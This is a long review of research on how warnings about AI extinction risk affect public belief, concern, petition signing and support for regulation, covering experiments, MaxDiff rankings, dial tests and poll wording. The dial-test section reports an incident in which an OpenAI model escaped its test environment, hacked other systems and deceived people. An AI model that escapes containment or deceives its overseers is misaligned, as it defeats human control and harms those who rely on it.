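The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing existential harm. In the first study, ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7% of the scale's range, and the third study found nearly the same rise. On the ten-point scale, the rise was only about half as large relative to the scale's range, and it was not significant after correction.

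Someone can think AI is capable of ending humanity without expecting it to, so a better test of whether people believed the warning would be whether it made them think an existential catastrophe in the next ten years was more likely. Participants answered a question about that likelihood, but the article gives no estimate of how much the headlines changed their answers.

The headlines may also have made AI look more dangerous in general. In the first study, they raised AI's perceived capability to cause immediate harms nearly two-thirds as much as its perceived capability to cause existential ones, although none of the headlines was about immediate harms. The third study found a smaller rise, which was not statistically significant after correction. The distraction hypothesis predicts a change in the opposite direction.

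Participants in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. But they rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally, which is surprising if they took existential harm to mean human extinction. Perhaps they gave lower impact ratings to outcomes they found hard to believe, in which case the ratings partly measured belief.

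### Whether concern about present harms falls

The best evidence for distraction comes from the second study, where the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points. The adjusted P-value of 0.051 is just above the conventional threshold of 0.05, but the result is still evidence of distraction, almost as strong as it would have been at 0.049.

In the third study, which was partly a replication, the rating rose by 0.11 points. The unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.15, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A fall as large as 0.42 is therefore unlikely, at least among the Americans who took part.

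The two estimates are 0.53 points apart, or at least two and a half standard errors, which is more than chance usually produces. Differences between the studies might explain the gap. In the second study, half the participants were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms, whereas participants in the third study rated all of them. Alternatively, the fall may have been the most extreme of many estimates and partly a fluke. Averaging the two results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a fall of between 0.15 and 0.2 points, just short of statistical significance. A large distraction effect is therefore unlikely, but the experiments don't rule out a small one.

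The claim in the paper's title that existential risk narratives "do not distract" is a little stronger than this evidence supports. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Others have drawn a broad lesson from the paper. For example, a LessWrong forum post cites it under the title *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*.

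Rating scales are also a poor way to detect competition for attention, because people can give every problem a high score. Someone could remain just as worried about biased hiring software and still think legislators should deal with extinction first. A ranking forces people to choose which problem matters more. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings in their first two studies, and asked how important people considered other social issues, but the article reports neither result.

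Warnings of extinction could also distract newsrooms, legislatures and foundations without changing what individual readers think. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI make documented harms less visible.

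Researchers cannot randomly assign legislatures to hear about extinction, so the evidence on how they respond is weaker. *Attention on existential risk from AI* describes what happened in 2023, after the subject became prominent. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, so it gives no sign that attention to extinction had displaced these issues. At the British AI Safety Summit a few days later, however, three of the four discussions of risk concerned subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to harms such as bias.

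Philanthropists also kept funding work on present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. But the grants might have grown more without the talk of extinction.

The post also analyses Google searches, and finds that greater interest in existential risk was associated with slightly less interest in copyright and slightly more in the Algorithmic Justice League. Most of the other estimates were close to zero. The author, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about extinction, acknowledges that the statistical model leaves out other influences. Together, these records provide some evidence against a large and immediate loss of attention, but they cover only a few months, and funders and lawmakers often take longer than that to change their priorities.

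### Support for regulation and a pause

Campaigners probably care more about whether a warning wins support for a policy than about how people rate AI's capabilities. Hoes and Gilardi asked about a petition for responsible AI development in their first two studies, and also about AI governance in the second. They dropped these questions from the third study, and the published article doesn't report the answers to any of them. The article's findings about belief therefore can't show whether extinction headlines help or hurt a campaign for regulation.

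*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a master's dissertation by Johanna at the University of Oxford, describes an experiment in which 1,200 Americans either read one of three articles or were assigned to a control group. All three articles explained that future AI systems might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One emphasized the danger, another emphasized promising ways to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

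The frightening article raised people's estimates of existential risk the most. Of those who read it, 9% called the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who called it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. The article also raised support the most for a proposed six-month pause in some AI development, but people found it less credible than the hopeful article.

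All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support was highest among people who read the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were not significant. A warning of catastrophe can therefore increase support for regulation whether its tone is frightened or hopeful, though tone seems to matter more for support for a pause.

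Johanna attributes these effects mainly to fear, the credibility of the article and people's belief that regulation would work. The experiment can't confirm this because it randomly assigned articles, not emotions, and people who already favoured a pause may have been more easily frightened. With only one article for each tone, some other difference between the articles could also explain the results. Johanna also advises caution because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

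Warnings about less extreme harms can also change opinion. In May 2024, about 3,000 American adults read a short definition of AI, and about half then read a mock news article of about 400 words on either its benefits or its risks, such as lost jobs and surveillance. The article on risks lowered expectations of AI's effects on work, health care and other parts of life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, twice as much as the article on benefits raised them. The article on risks increased the importance people attached to federal regulation by only 0.21 points. This experiment is one reason Hou and colleagues chose risk-oriented articles for their study of humanlike language.

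The 0.80-point shift may be somewhat exaggerated. The survey excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on the page with the article, but the control group had no article. The control group therefore probably kept more people who were barely paying attention, so the groups were no longer fully comparable.

A single sentence about the end of humanity seems to affect people's views much less than a whole article does. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, told some Americans that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Among these people, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no such sentence and 59% of those who read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference. The study predates the release of ChatGPT, and few people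 had used anything like it at the time.

Concrete detail may be one reason why longer warnings have more effect. In an experiment described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a harm such as a deepfake or biased facial recognition. Every story raised concern, but stories about one victim raised it more than versions that described the same problem with statistics. Extinction has no victims yet, but a writer can invent one. The most compelling story in the experiment was hypothetical and described the victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed.

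### Written arguments and the opinion of experts

Articles contain many claims at once, but *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal attempt to find out which individual arguments for AI risk work best. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked Americans how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". Each person then read one of eleven short arguments and answered again.

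One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. It had the same introduction as the others, which promised an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. People found it the third most compelling, yet it was the third worst at raising their estimates, so how compelling they found an argument was a poor guide to whether it had persuaded them.

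In the main poll of 500 people, 65% gave the same probability before and after reading, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. If people had been equally likely to move in either direction, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in fifteen. Excluding the decoy, the average estimate of the danger rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Estimates were already high before people read anything, with an average of 24% and a median of 11%.

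The argument from expert opinion did worst, even though people who warn about AI rely on it constantly. Participants read that experts give extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%", and one reader of the results suggested that someone who had just answered 20% might reasonably conclude that the experts were less worried. The median answer was 11%, so most people had started above the experts' figure. Advocates who quote a number they find alarming could therefore reassure much of their audience.

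This explanation is plausible but untested. A simple experiment could test it by telling some people that experts worry about extinction, without giving a number, and telling others that experts put the probability at 5% or 20%. The ranking of the arguments is also uncertain, because only about 45 people read each one. If they changed their answers at the same rate as other participants, only about 16 did so. The small samples also weaken the finding that the best arguments were about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as people building catastrophic tools, rather than about machines as a new species.

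Counterarguments seem to have mattered more than the choice of argument. In an early round with 40 people, each argument came with objections listed below it. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates and seven raised them. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in eighty. When AI Impacts removed the objections, estimates rose on average. This compares successive polls, not randomly assigned groups, but it fits Chong and Druckman's finding that a message that works on its own may not work when people also see an opposing one.

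### Before-and-after studies

AI Impacts' decoy also shows why experiments need a control group. Some people change their answer when asked the same question twice, whatever they read in between. Others guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of such risks, has run several studies without this safeguard. Its *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* reports ten surveys of 50 people each, all American or Dutch, in December 2022. Everyone read an article or watched a video about the danger and answered the same questions before and after. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

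That is about five times the rise that AI Impacts found. The difference may be because articles and videos are more persuasive than short written arguments, or because people had heard less about AI in 2022. Without a control group that saw something unrelated, no one can tell how much of the rise came from the warnings.

The headline measure of "awareness" would also count some random changes in people's answers as successes. Participants listed three events that might cause human extinction, and the study counted a success whenever AI appeared for the first time or moved up the list. It counted a move down the list as no effect. By this measure, 40% of people became more aware.

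The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven recent news items, again with 50 people per item. *AI X-risk in the News* reports that the largest rise in estimates of extinction, 11 points, followed an article in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky that called for shutting AI development down. A gentler Time article by two other writers raised them by about four points. This gives some support to the use of blunt language, though the articles differed in much more than bluntness.

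The study suggests that warnings work better when they come from trusted publishers. More than 80% of participants had some trust in the Economist, CNBC, CNN or Time, compared with fewer than 60% for Fox News, whose article and video did worst on some measures. But the outlets covered different stories. The Fox video was about the White House's response to concerns about AI, while CNN interviewed the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A commenter also warned that 74% of people on Prolific had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. An audience that favored Trump might trust Fox more and CNN less.

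In the same round of surveys, reported in the Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*, the share of people who said that laboratories should pause the training of systems more capable than GPT-4 rose from 24% to 39% after watching a video. The share who supported a government-imposed pause rose from 22% to 35%. Support afterwards was highest among people who had watched the CNBC and CNN videos. Both videos argued for a pause, so viewers may have been responding to the proposal more than to the threat of extinction. With 50 people per video, the percentage for each video has a margin of error of about 14 points.

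Some surveys rely on people's own accounts of how their minds changed, which are weaker evidence than even a before-and-after comparison. Wilson reports that after three minutes of material, 79% of people described themselves as more concerned about catastrophic risks and 80% as more supportive of federal regulation.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people who attended a lecture at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who wrote the book with Yudkowsky, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put objections to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

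The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the reported medians are the midpoints of these ranges, so a few people moving up one range can shift the median by 20 points. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 did not change their estimate, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

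Chance is not a good explanation for 29 rises and six falls. Kestin and Soares compare how well two hypotheses predict this split: that 29 in every 35 changes are upward, which fits the data best, and that rises and falls are equally likely. The likelihood ratio is

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ / (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734.

The split is thus about 3,700 times more probable under the first hypothesis, but the ratio would be the same if all 29 of those people had only wanted to please the speaker. The event lasted only about an hour, so outside news probably did not cause the change. It is harder to tell whether people changed their minds or only their answers, because anonymous surveys reduce the pressure to agree but do not remove it. A comparison with a similar audience at an unrelated lecture would have helped, as would another survey a month later.

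The audience was also unusually concerned about AI. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Only half of the roughly 180 people present answered both surveys, and those who left early or skipped the second may have been less impressed. The surveys therefore can't show how the public would respond to the same talk. They also can't show whether the book's blunt title attracts more people than it repels, because anyone put off by it probably didn't attend.

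Newcomers to the subject seemed to change their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who said they had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. However, the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and someone who had just heard a surprising argument might decide that they had known very little beforehand.

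If warnings have more effect on people new to the idea, the older studies may overstate their effect today. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* tracks how many Americans mention AI when asked to name three possible causes of human extinction. The share rose from 7% in December 2022 to 15% in April 2024, around the time of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, and to 34% in the latest survey, in 2026.

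## Tests of which AI risk messages move people to act

Someone who comes to see extinction as more likely may still do nothing about it. Since 2025, several organisations have therefore run tests to find out which warnings lead people to sign petitions, write to their representatives or change their votes. In two tests that ranked extinction against other harms from AI, extinction came last. Some advocates conclude that campaigns should start with harms such as lost jobs, while others think the public needs to hear plainly that AI could kill everyone.

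### How a MaxDiff ranking works

One of the two rankings comes from the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,063 Americans from 20 and 21 October 2025. The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three for each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They varied the tactics, such as stating a risk, appealing to consensus or telling a story.

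The survey used MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling). Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages chosen at random from a set of 18. Each person saw each message about 3.3 times on average, and each message appeared roughly 3,500 times across the whole sample.

Unlike a rating scale, MaxDiff forces people to choose, much as a campaign has to choose what to put on a leaflet.

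The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as least compelling from the number of times they picked it as most compelling, then divide by the number of times they saw it. Every question adds one "most" and one "least", so the scores of all the messages must average around zero. More complex statistical models refine the scores, but the scores still only show how the tested messages compare with each other.

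In this invented example, 100 people each see the same four messages once. The last two columns give two possible effects of each message on the share of people who would sign a petition, compared with reading nothing.

| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score | Possible effect A | Possible effect B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +0.30 | +8 points | 0 |
| Children | 30 | 20 | +0.10 | +7 points | −1 point |
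| Weapons | 20 | 30 | −0.10 | +6 points | −2 points |
| Extinction | 10 | 40 | −0.30 | +5 points | −3 points |

Every message wins signatures in case A and none does in case B, but the MaxDiff scores are the same. Extinction comes last in both cases because a ranking always puts one message last. A campaign that fears extinction would lose only three points by saying so in case A, and might decide that being candid is worth the loss. In case B, talking about extinction would drive people away.

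Seismic's test didn't include a control group that saw no message, so it can show which messages people preferred but not whether any of them worked. Even the ranking of the messages could be wrong, since people may misjudge what persuades them, as they did with AI Impacts' decoy about music production.

### What Americans chose

Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children also did very well, and their scores varied the least, so wording seemed to matter less for that theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came next, with modest scores. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest score overall.

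The abstract describes existential risk as the lowest theme "across all demographics", which slightly overstates the result. Existential risk ranked last or second-last for most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. People aged 25 to 34 responded best to inequality, and the messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. Even people without children ranked concern for children second.

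The survey collected enough choices per message to measure the appeal of each sentence quite precisely. It measured the appeal of the themes less precisely, because only three sentences represented each one. A single message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," lowered the average for the mental health theme. Without it, the average would have been about zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as most and least compelling about equally often. Three different sentences about existential risk might also have scored better or worse.

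Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people respond to what is concrete and immediate, but their ranking only partly fits this. Weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic danger that few Americans have experienced, ranked above both inequality and mental health, which affect people every day. The researchers suggest that current worries about global security raised the scores for weapons. Another possible explanation is that people care more about whether they can picture a harm than about whether it has already happened. Everyone can picture a bomb, just as readers could picture the hypothetical victim of a nerve agent in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*.

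Nobody in the survey took any action, though the researchers also present their results as showing which topics "truly drive action". Their own focus groups give a reason to doubt that the top theme, jobs, leads to political action. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and they tended to think it was up to them to retrain. A worker could sincerely pick the message about jobs as the most compelling and respond only by retraining.

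### A trial that included a petition

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, proposed a study that would come closer to measuring action. In its funding request on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it planned to randomly assign people to read about different harms from AI. It would then measure both what they intended to do and what they did, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

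*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology entrepreneur new to AI safety, reports a preregistered trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026. On an index of willingness to act, messages about environmental harms scored 100, lost jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

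A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers set the most motivating harm at 100 and scored the others relative to it. If so, a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people were willing to act. The post gives the share of people who signed the petition but not how it differed between harms. That difference would be more useful than the index because it would show how many signatures a campaign might lose by talking about extinction. It would also be hard to measure. If the trial had eight groups, as proposed, each contained about 430 people, and comparing two groups would reliably detect only a gap of about eight percentage points or more in the share who signed.

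Extinction came last in both the British trial and Seismic's survey. Because the two used different methods in different countries, the result is less likely to be due to the wording of one set of messages. The results for jobs differed: they ranked first in Seismic's survey but well below the environment in the trial. Seismic's six themes did not include environmental harm, so a campaigner who relied on that survey alone would have missed what may be the most motivating subject.

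According to the post, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act on harms happening now and on harms to others they felt responsible for. But like Johanna's experiment on fear, the trial seems not to have randomly assigned emotions, so anger may not have caused the action.

The post also compares the largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, with a petition against a data centre in a small town in Pennsylvania. About 300 people attended the protest in London in February 2026, while more than 1,800 signed the petition, and the project was cancelled. This is weak evidence about which message moves more people to act, because signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to a march, and residents had a realistic chance of stopping one building. A better comparison would offer people the same action with similar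 chances of success.

### Why extinction might rank low

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why messages about existential risk did poorly. The first is terror management theory, which holds that people who are reminded of death defend themselves by avoiding the subject or clinging to what they already believe. The second is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. People with this bias may dismiss a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself. The third is the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so the idea may remain abstract.

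The researchers acknowledge that they inferred these explanations from work on other subjects and did not test them on AI. The MaxDiff ranking cannot test them because it records which message people chose, not why. Someone who picked extinction as least compelling might have been frightened of death, but might also have found the claim unbelievable, thought nothing could be done, or disliked the wording.

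Some other evidence in the paper fits poorly with a general aversion to death. Focus group participants repeatedly brought up the suicides of two teenagers who had used chatbots, and the researchers think such stories explain much of why messages about children did so well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet they did better than two themes that don't have to. Perhaps people find other people's deaths easier to think about than their own. An experiment could test this narrower theory by comparing a warning that "you and your family" will die with one about deaths in a distant city.

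Exponential growth bias is also an odd explanation for a reaction to a short slogan like "everyone dies", which people can understand without understanding exponential growth. The bias could matter more for long scenarios that describe progress accelerating month by month.

The self-reference effect is more plausible, and it would help explain the appeal of messages about jobs and children. The researchers use it to explain an apparent exception, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which they credit with changing opinion about nuclear war. They argue that many viewers at the time personally remembered bombed cities. But if memories of an earlier war can make a future nuclear war feel personal, memories of a pandemic or of an AI system that went wrong might do the same for an AI catastrophe.

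Trippenbach and colleagues make their strongest claim in a footnote, suggesting that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging" with existential risk. This is hard to believe, because warnings raised people's estimates of the danger in experiments such as those of Hoes and Gilardi. Most people can apparently take in a warning of extinction when they have a few minutes to read about it, though they may still find other messages more compelling.

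The paper also cites Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but remained rare. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much higher in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at about the same time. Stories about suicide may well have led people to look up regulation, but the data can't show that the same people made both searches, and they partly reflect media coverage of each subject. The researchers call this evidence illustrative.

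These findings come from people who recommend the strategy that their data support. They want to prevent catastrophic risks, and they think a public movement about everyday harms is the best way to do it. They take extinction seriously, and their aim gives them no obvious reason to play down the risk. But they work in public campaigning and policy advocacy, and the paper is partly an argument for a kind of campaign, so it deserves the same scrutiny as a study by an organisation that had already decided to campaign on extinction.

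### Dial tests and a real incident

Dial tests measure reactions throughout a speech, so they can show when a warning loses its audience. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants heard a script that argued for safety rules. It began with present problems, such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children, then turned to future catastrophes and ended with six proposals for government action. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory reporting of dangerous incidents and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis.

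In the first round, the script justified worry about catastrophe by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Perhaps conservatives distrusted these men, or wondered why anyone would build something so dangerous. Both groups supported the six proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

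Before the second round, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. An OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of this incident, which most participants had not heard about. Many were horrified, and people who might have dismissed warnings of a catastrophe as scaremongering now found one plausible. Engagious describes the persuasive effect as sizable.

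This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to talk about catastrophic risk, but the two rounds do not show what caused it. The incident or the removal of the executives could explain the change, but the new script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, which gave participants a familiar reference point, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Different people may also have attended the two rounds, and they had heard different news.

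The groups were also probably small. Engagious gives no participant numbers, but if each group had eight people, each round included 16 conservatives. Comparing the two rounds would then reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, which is very large for a change to part of a script. Focus group members also influence one another, so 16 people in two groups provide less information than 16 people interviewed separately.

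A larger experiment could find the cause by randomly assigning people to one of four otherwise identical scripts, with the executives' warnings, the incident, both or neither. If the incident was responsible, both scripts that included it should do better, and adding the executives' warnings should make little difference. If conservatives were reacting against the executives, removing their warnings should help even without the incident.

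The dial tests also suggest that people judge proposals separately from the arguments for them. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals liked the measures but doubted that the government would enforce them competently. Participants were also unimpressed by a rival script that promised great gains in health, food production and the economy.

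Diffusion's *UK Compass* reports a similar preference for specific proposals in Britain. It combined focus groups, a survey of 2,911 adults that YouGov ran in December 2025, and dial tests of five policy messages. Messages about concrete policies, such as protecting copyright, investing in infrastructure and safeguarding workers, scored between 71 and 76 out of 100.

The highest-scoring messages named someone responsible, described a tangible consequence and proposed a clear remedy. Hopeful messages with no named actor or concrete plan scored well while people were listening, but lost their appeal when people thought them over, and divided supporters of different parties. A campaign that looked only at the moment-by-moment scores would have chosen the wrong message.

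Diffusion's recipe is sensible but needs more evidence. Its three ingredients can be combined in eight ways, and five messages cannot cover them all. The winning messages also concerned different policies, some of which may be more popular than others. The tests did not compare extinction with everyday harms. In the survey, respondents expected AI to reduce privacy and replace low-paid jobs, and worried about both. They also feared AI's role in biological weapons and nuclear control, but these dangers felt more distant. Extinction may rank low for the same reason, since people can fear something without expecting it to happen.

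### Starting with present harms or naming extinction

People who want to start with present harms may still think other harms are worse. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that outrage over chatbots and suicide will produce laws that also help prevent catastrophes, such as required testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They compare this to environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about air, wildlife and energy. They admit that a campaign might win only parental controls, which would calm the public without making advanced AI safer.

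*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives examples of narrow harms that led to broad laws. In Britain, the death of a teenager, Molly Russell, after she saw harmful material on social media helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which the government has since extended to AI chatbots. In California, a scandal over Facebook data led to a privacy law that about twenty states have copied. These cases show that a narrow harm can lead to a broad law, but they were chosen because that happened. A fair estimate of how often it happens would also count the scandals that produced a weak law or none. The paper calls the link between everyday harms and rules for the most advanced AI the least proven part of its argument.

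The same post cites a Seismic survey in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, despite more warnings. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls, including one by Seismic, as showing that concern held steady at around 60%. The figures may come from different questions, so they should not be used as evidence that concern collapsed until someone has compared answers to the same question.

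The opposing strategy is to tell people directly that AI could kill them. Its best-known advocate is Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he urges people, including those who work in AI policy, to say what they believe about these dangers "loudly and often". He argues that listeners copy the speaker's attitude, so they are more likely to take the threat seriously if the speaker treats it as serious and obvious than if the speaker seems ashamed of believing in it.

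This is partly a claim about delivery, which neither MaxDiff nor a written article can test. It rests on Soares' experience of many conversations, from which he may have learned a lot, but people who disagree with a speaker often stay polite. A speaker can also state a frightening conclusion confidently without treating it as obvious, and sceptical listeners may trust a speaker more if he admits that thoughtful people reject it.

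At Soares' Harvard event, the share of people who strongly agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, according to Kestin and Soares. The audience was receptive, and there was no control group. Advocates of plain speaking also point to successes with lawmakers. Although the LessWrong post opposes starting with extinction, it praises a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI for using that approach to win over more than a hundred British parliamentarians.

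Messages about extinction may also rank low because the public has barely heard the argument. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there was a "massive awareness gap", which he wants to close with help from online video creators. AI safety donors had spent the previous decade trying to persuade elite institutions, not the public. A one-sentence message about jobs can rely on things people already know and fear, while one about extinction has to introduce a strange idea and defend it. MaxDiff may therefore underrate a message that works well when someone has time to explain it. But campaigns often get only one sentence, so the disadvantage is real even if better explanations could overcome it.

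Plain speaking also has an advantage that a ranking of messages can't measure. People who join a campaign because they worry about children using chatbots may leave once the government restricts that use. A campaign to halt the development of superintelligence needs supporters who agree that a halt is necessary, and they probably won't agree without hearing why. People may also feel deceived if they learn that a campaign's leaders had a different fear all along. Neither the Seismic survey nor the account of the British trial offers evidence on whether this happens.

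Some people reject both strategies. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht warns that safety advocates are "summoning spirits" they cannot control. If a mass movement sets its own demands, even the most motivating message could lead to policies the advocates never wanted. Trippenbach and colleagues partly agree and advise against building a popular movement focused narrowly on catastrophic risk.

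### An experiment that could separate them

The two strategies overlap. Engagious' script started with present harms and went on to catastrophe, and someone who names extinction in the first sentence can discuss jobs in the second. A useful experiment would therefore vary the order of topics as well as the content.

An experiment could randomly assign people to five groups. Four would read about AI's present harms only, extinction only, present harms and then extinction, or extinction and then present harms. The fifth would read something unrelated to AI. All the articles would be equally long and vivid and attributed to the same person, and each would have several versions so that one bad sentence couldn't decide the result. Afterwards, everyone could sign two real petitions, one for compulsory safety testing and the other for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

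The petition for a halt matters most, because both sides could be right about the petition for testing. If articles that start with present harms win more signatures for testing but no more for a halt, they attract supporters who will not go as far as Soares wants. If they also win more signatures for a halt, the case for naming extinction first becomes much weaker. If the articles about extinction win about as many signatures for testing and more for a halt, their low MaxDiff scores matter little.

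The researchers should contact participants again a month later to see who still supports the petitions and who has written to a representative. They could also show half of each group a reply from an opponent, because real campaigns face opposition. To test Soares' claim about delivery, they need a separate comparison in which an actor reads the same script once confidently and once with embarrassment.

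Such an experiment would be expensive because it would need many participants. If 25% of one group signed a petition, detecting a rise to 28% in another with 80% power would take about 3,400 people per group, or 17,000 across five groups. The experiment also could not show whether laws about everyday harms later lead to laws about catastrophic ones, which depends on legislatures and takes years. But it would measure how many signatures campaigners gain or lose by mentioning extinction, which none of the published rankings does.

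## How question wording changes what polls report

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that polls Americans about AI, asked 1,007 likely voters about a ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's. According to its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 21% chose the ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards, but 63% did when the alternative was no regulation. The same people answered both questions, and the description of the ban barely changed. Campaigners for a ban and AI companies could each quote an accurate figure from this poll to support their position.

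### Two results for one ban

The poll used forced-choice questions, which ask people to pick between stated options. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording. The ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build more powerful systems, until research proved they would be safe. Many people would call this a pause. Under the standards option, companies would have to add guardrails against extreme risks, including AI that helps create bioweapons or evades human control. Under the no-regulation option, users of AI would bear all responsibility for illegal activity.

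| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |

The 63% and 21% figures measure support for a ban against different alternatives, the first against no regulation and the second against standards. A voter who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least would choose the ban in the first question and reject it in the second without changing her mind. At least 42% of voters (63 minus 21) chose the ban over no regulation but not over standards. Since only 13% were unsure when the alternative was standards, at least 29% of all voters must have switched from the ban to standards.

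The 63% therefore includes many people who would rather have something else, while the 21% leaves out people who would accept a ban if they couldn't get standards. The 63% would be the better guide if Congress had to vote on a ban and no other bill could pass, but the 21% would be more useful if a bill for mandatory standards were also available.

The wording also somewhat favored standards over the ban. The question presented standards as a way to address two frightening dangers but mentioned no dangers in the ban option. Someone worried about losing control of AI could reasonably have thought that standards would solve the problem. Supporters of a ban would dispute that, but the question did not include their argument.

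The poll's three central questions mention neither slower innovation nor competition from China, although the report says they presented regulation "with the counterargument attached". Some other questions in the poll did include a counterargument. The 78% who preferred standards to no regulation were choosing between a policy whose benefits were stated and one for which none were given.

Questions about data centres produced a similar pattern. When the alternative was a local data centre with no rules specific to AI, 57% of voters wanted to ban new data centres from their community, compared with 38% when the alternative came with guardrails. These guardrails could include retraining for workers as well as safety requirements, so the help with jobs may have attracted some voters.

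These results come from changing the options, which changes the question's content. The poll did not test whether calling the same policy a "pause" instead of a "ban" would increase support for it.

### Eight questions about oversight

The AI Policy Institute also compared eight questions about federal oversight of advanced AI. Support ranged from 59% to 78%.

| Oversight option | Alternative | For oversight | Against |
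|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
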